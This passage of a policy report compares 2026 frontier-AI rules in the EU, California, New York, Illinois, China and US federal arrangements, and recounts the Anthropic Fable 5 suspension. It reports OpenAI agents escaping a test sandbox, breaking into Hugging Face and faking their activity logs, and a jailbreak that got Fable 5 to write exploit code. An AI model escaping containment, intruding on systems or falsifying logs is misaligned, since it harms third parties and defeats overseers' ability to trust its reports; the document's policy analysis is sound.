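- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports, but officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

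Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law does not give the state power to delay a release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The largest difference is New York's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act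 for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could use this power to adapt the details to new kinds of model without another vote of the legislature.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It does not show whether a model is safe, so filing it is closer to registration than to licensing. Large developers share the department's costs of running the disclosure system.

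Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

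Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

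Under California's approach, the state mostly sees what a company chooses to write about itself. An audit could fill that gap, but an auditor checks whether the company follows the law, and a company could comply fully while releasing a model that others consider too dangerous.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. Even so, a company that has a serious incident in 2027 may have to notify four authorities, two of them in Illinois.

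### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computation is behind them. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers public chatbots and works much like licensing, because providers wait to launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices accept the filing.

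The assessment covers different dangers from those in the American laws. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The provider tests its service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

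### The duties compared

| | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | What the developer sends or publishes | By when | Does the public see it? | Can the authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Reaching or expecting to reach the threshold; release; a serious incident | Notification; safety framework and model report under the Code; incident report | Notification: two weeks. Model report: by release, with a possible 15-business-day extension. Incidents: 2 to 15 days | Mostly no; some summaries | No approval needed, but the Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
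| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Release; internal use; a critical safety incident | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries; incident report | Transparency report: by release. Summaries: usually every three months. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Framework and transparency report only | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Operating in the state; release; a critical safety incident | Disclosure statement; framework; transparency report; incident report | Statement: before operating. Incidents: 72 hours | Framework and transparency report | No approval of models |
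| Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Internal use; a critical safety incident; from 2028, the yearly audit | Internal-use summaries; incident report; from 2028, framework and audit | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Framework | No |
| China | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Opening the service to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before launch, in practice | The authorities publish lists of accepted services | Yes |

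### One model's filings

A hypothetical American company has revenue above $500 million and has signed the EU's Code. It plans a model that will take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, then releases it in California and the EU on 1 October 2026.

The company settles its training plan on 1 April. It now knows the model will pass the EU threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 April, almost six months before release. California does not require such a notice.

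In July, employees start using the model in their own work. The company reports to California's Office of Emergency Services at the end of each quarter, so the office receives its summary of the risks from this internal use on 30 September, one day before the launch. If the company had chosen a different reasonable schedule and told the office in writing, the summary might have arrived after the launch.

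On 1 October, the company publishes its system card, which includes the transparency report for California, and gives the AI Office its model report. If it sends only an interim version and the office accepts the delay, the full report is due by 22 October. For the EU, the company also publishes a summary of the training material. Neither authority has to reply, and the model goes on sale in both places on 1 October.

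If a company discovers on 2 November that it lost control of a model and that this caused a death, its first report is due by 12 November in the EU and by 17 November in California. If more lives are in immediate danger, the company must alert an authority in California by 3 November.

Now suppose the model broke into another firm's computers and nobody was hurt. Under the EU's Code, the company would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach by 7 November. Under California's SB 53, it might have nothing to report, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. If training had taken only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's duties would still apply, but SB 53 would not cover the model.

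### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. His firm represents developers before the AI Office, so he was probably in a position to know, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

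According to Mondaq, the requests came in two sets. The first set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that some of the most advanced developers received these requests. The second set asked more than 30 companies to provide detailed summaries of their training material and explain how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published such summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

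Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's more detailed account gives the same number for questions about copyright, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named the companies that received requests. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the AI Office can do its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate.

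On 11 September, the Commission also publicly mentioned its strongest power. When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, and that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Such a warning may influence a company even if the Commission never acts on it, but there is no public evidence yet that this warning has changed a release.

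California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a company test and broke into Hugging Face. The law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

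KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not cover the incident. The law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is stronger, because the exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to evaluations designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which could arguably count as deceiving the company under the law. However, the deception would also have to materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and the state did not accept that the incident qualified.

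According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators amended the bill to narrow some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every failed test or minor breach, but the state may not learn of a near miss while there is still time to prevent something worse. New York's definition uses the same wording for loss of control and deception, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore have led to a faster report of the Hugging Face intrusion only if the intrusion had met that definition.

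It is also not clear how well companies comply with the rest of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", but she did not accuse a particular company. Outsiders can check the published frameworks and transparency reports, but they can't tell whether a company has filed its internal-use summaries and incident reports, which are confidential. The investigation into the OpenAI intrusion announced by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could reveal more information.

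Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in this argument as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, and nobody can now test it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53. Chen (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that the company wants the law to cover incidents during training and evaluation.

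Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose what they find, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion, since the state learned of the most prominent incident of the law's first year without a report under the law. In November the state government recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these proposals are not law.

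## What does the United States ask developers to do voluntarily?

Besides CAISI's testing agreements, the US federal government has two voluntary arrangements with frontier developers, both added by President Trump in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, invites developers to let officials examine models with strong hacking abilities before other outsiders receive them. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to control their models more closely and hire outside auditors.

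### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

An AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or help the software's owners repair them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Much of the order is about defence. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and repairs are distributed, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools.

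Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, covers unreleased models. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

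The order's threshold measures hacking ability, which is closer to the danger the government is worried about than the computation measured by the EU and California thresholds. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the test is secret, companies cannot run it on their own models, so the order lets developers ask the government during development whether a model meets the definition. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

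If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early, as in a limited preview. The order invites developers to choose these partners together with the government, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to a group that included large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order.

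Press accounts often leave out this intermediate step. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, for example, describes access up to 30 days before companies release their models. The difference affects how much time officials have. If a company planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on 31 March and to everyone on 1 May, the government's access could begin on 1 March, two months before general release. If the company skipped the preview for banks, it is unclear from the text when the 30 days would start. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be within the order.

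The order has no procedure for what happens if a model alarms the officials who test it. They could warn the developer, which would then decide whether to delay the release. On the scale of influence set out earlier, the government is consulted about whether and when to release the model. It has more influence over who gets the model first, because it helps select the partners, but the order does not specify who decides if it and the developer disagree.

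Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and insider risk, such as an official leaking or stealing the model. These conditions protect the company's secrets and keep a dangerous model away from attackers, but they could also keep the test results from the public. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court against the government, so a developer seeking a legal remedy for a leak would need to rely on another law or a separate agreement.

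The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, among others. The order does not name CAISI.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law and the order leaves intact agencies' powers under existing laws. The government used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic in 2026, and some critics claim that review has become licensing in practice.

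PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the underlying logic of Trump's order and President Biden's 2023 order "structurally identical", since both let the government learn about powerful models before the public gets them. But Biden's order made companies report their own test results, while Trump's is voluntary and limited to cyber capabilities. Trump's order does offer officials the model itself, so they do not have to rely on the developer's account.

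### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He also said he did not want the government to slow down innovation. Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected. According to PPC Land, one of the objectors was David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, who reportedly warned the president that a voluntary review could become one that companies could not refuse.

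Politico published the draft the next day. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before other trusted partners received it, while some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change BGR found was that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

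News outlets disagreed about how much Trump had changed the draft order before signing it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the new version scaled down federal oversight. The Washington Times (2026) highlighted the clause against licensing, as if the draft had lacked it. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) called the two texts "nearly identical", and BGR does not list the clause as a notable change, so it may well have been in the draft already.

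The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more than the similar wording suggests, because developers now release new versions so quickly that a model could be replaced before a 90-day review ended. OpenAI, for example, planned to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra the month after Astra. With 90-day reviews, the government would have had to start reviewing the successor before Astra was on sale. But 30 days leaves little time for a second look like the one CAISI needed with ChatGPT Agent. The shorter review addresses the complaint about delay but not Sacks's worry, because pressure to take part could turn a 30-day review into a requirement as easily as a 90-day one.

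Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described the order as an important step. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions with "broad stakeholder input". But the order directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and gives no role to the public.

### The framework of August 2026

Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) calculated in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the 60 days would end on 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date when companies would start to use them.

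Developers can volunteer to have their models tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of what is known about the tests comes from officials and the order itself. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework that sets out how the review works is not classified, but the White House kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

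In August the administration showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights were mostly left out, according to Semafor reporting summarised in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

At least one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has gone through a review. Around the time of its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted it to the government, and he called the process "productive". CBS News reported no findings from the review. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or disclose that a review took place, so outsiders know about this one because Altman mentioned it.

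In September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished, with no indication of when it would be released. The White House did not respond to the network's repeated requests for comment. There appears to be no report of a release between then and early December.

### Should the framework stay secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail or refuse them, and so stay below the threshold without making the model less dangerous. Foreign governments and criminals could see which kinds of attack American officials expect and which they have overlooked, and could use the tests to measure and improve their own models. Once test questions are on the internet, they can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

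These reasons are much weaker for the framework. A company could know whom to contact, how long a review lasts and what protections its model will receive without learning any test questions. The EU publishes the Code of Practice that sets out what developers should give its AI Office, and UK AISI describes its simulated networks and reports how far each model got. The executive order already names cyber capability as the subject, which weakens the possible objection that even a description of the procedure would show what the government is looking for.

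More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in a September letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, led the letter. According to Stan, one of their arguments is that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Unlike competitors without a copy, a company that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch dates around a review, and one that saw a draft could also ask for changes.

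How much this harms smaller companies is uncertain. If only the largest developers can train a model that crosses the threshold, few others will need a review. But because the threshold is secret, a small company cannot easily tell how close it is. Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from learning early whether a model is covered, because they cannot undo publication. Many of them also publish without the limited preview that the order's 30 days are counted from.

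The other argument for publication is accountability. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. Unless the framework is published, outsiders can't check whether officials treat competing companies alike or keep to the voluntary terms of the order. CAISI has also stopped publishing its own assessments, so the public can see neither the rules nor the results. Publishing the procedure while keeping the benchmark classified would address most of these complaints with little risk to security.

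### The White House accord of September 2026

The second arrangement followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems. On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the other signatories:

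- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI, now part of his company SpaceX

Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not on the list.

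The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full. First, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers.

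These controls apply during both training and deployment, so they cover models that no customer has used. They also address more dangers than Executive Order 14409 does. But the accord does not give officials access to any model, and none of the four layers requires a company to send an auditor's report to the government or publish it. Companies also do not have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, but the company still decides whether the model is safe enough to sell.

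Each company also finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. Two auditors could therefore apply different standards and both report that the controls work. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. This might reduce the differences between audits, but it would leave the industry to write the standards for its own audits.

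The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text only suggests that turning the steps into law later may make sense. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both committed to independent evaluators. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

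The promise of outside audits was a real change for the administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many of the groups best placed to do audits because those groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Public opinion may have helped change the administration's position. In a Quinnipiac University poll from around that time, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, and elections were due in November.

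### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. The table combines the accord's terms with the White House's statement after the meeting, as quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (CNA and Sputnik, 2026), from a Russian state news agency.

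| Layer of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

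The deadlines are voluntary, like the accord itself, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". They still make it easier to notice if a company falls behind, because having an auditor by 31 December is a specific target. The voluntary commitments of 2023 were often too vague for anyone to say whether a company had kept them.

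But most of the deadlines are for preparations. The companies must have a plan for their technical controls by the end of December, but the statement sets no date for the controls to be working. They must hire an auditor within four weeks of the meeting but have no deadline for a first audit.

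## How did the US government intervene in model releases in 2026?

The voluntary arrangements leave the release decision with the company. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models three days after their launch, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new models because officials asked it to. Some critics now say the United States has a licensing system in practice, although no federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

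### Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic itself decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April. The company gave the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Such a preview is meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model.

Anthropic already had contacts in the government. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions nearly two years of work with US officials on testing models before deployment. It also describes ten weeks of close work on the approach that became Executive Order 14409. That work would have begun around 21 April. The officials came from the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the national security agencies. The account does not describe what Anthropic told them before it announced Mythos Preview.

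Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to the model, largely because attackers using it could threaten the global financial system, according to Fortune (2026). This helps explain why he received a warning about Anthropic's next model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

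Anthropic had already given the government a preview of the model shortly after the order and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at launch that someone probably would eventually.

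Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

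Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of 12 June. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

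Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Americans could legally have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

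David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him comparing the result of the jailbreak to a working "cyber weapon" and accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

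Anthropic considered the finding minor. It had designed Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would still not be close to getting dangerous help. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers had obtained only responses that fell within this safety margin. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company also argued that every developer's safeguards have similar gaps, so recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

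Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence either side has offered, and outsiders with access to the same models and Amazon's report could repeat it. If it is right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that a criminal could not get elsewhere. But the comparison does not show what a more persistent attacker could have got. Anthropic considers the underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, so a serious failure of the safeguards would have been more dangerous than the same failure in a weaker model. The government may have had this danger in mind, but Lutnick's letter contained no analysis of it.

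Officials may have had other reasons for the export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that the Chinese government could gain access to Mythos, although it was unclear which organisation had accessed the model or how. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, celebrated the export controls.

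Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If officials were worried about the danger Amazon had demonstrated, it is hard to see why they would not restrict those models too. Singling out Anthropic makes more sense if they feared foreign access to the strongest model available.

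### How Anthropic restored access

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evidence behind his decision and his criteria for reversing it. They also asked whether officials had tested all comparable models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on an approved list, including their foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

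The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Afterward, Anthropic continued to coordinate with officials on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier to filter requests and answers. It reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

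Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, officials will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- The company will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
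- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The dispute had also shown that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. Such scores could give officials a clearer reason to act or hold back, although they will also affect the developers who propose the system.

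According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists rated highly the safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate. CAISI's part in the original decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

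But the blogger thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. CAISI would also have had little time to study Amazon's finding before the letter went out, since Jassy had told Bessent about it only the day before.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Before the launch, it showed government officials its plans and what the models could do, and the officials asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI agreed, gave a small group of trusted partners access to the models, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it.

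In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default", because delays keep the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It accepted a short-term delay because it saw this as the surest way to a general release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. It did not reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI wrote that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. But Altman had planned an open launch, so the government's request probably caused most of the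 delay.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI then released the models widely. Officials had changed the date of the general release and who could use the models first, apparently without a formal order. This is much clearer evidence of government influence over a launch than the published CAISI and UK AISI test results.

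### The autumn releases

The government's role was less visible in the autumn. Neither the government nor the developer published the findings of the GPT-6 Astra review. The review may have changed the model's safeguards or which customers got access first, or it may have had no effect.

There is less evidence that the government previewed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic had promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, a category that could include Fable 5.1. Google had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May and read a draft of the administration's review framework. These commitments make previews of both models plausible but do not prove that they took place.

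Because the framework is unpublished, it is also hard to tell whether either model qualified for a review. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as an open question.

### Could the government legally restrict the models?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology with military uses. Normally, the department publishes a rule that applies to every exporter. With an "is informed" letter, it privately tells one company that a specific transaction now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately.

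The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but this one covered foreigners everywhere, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented. The letter was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

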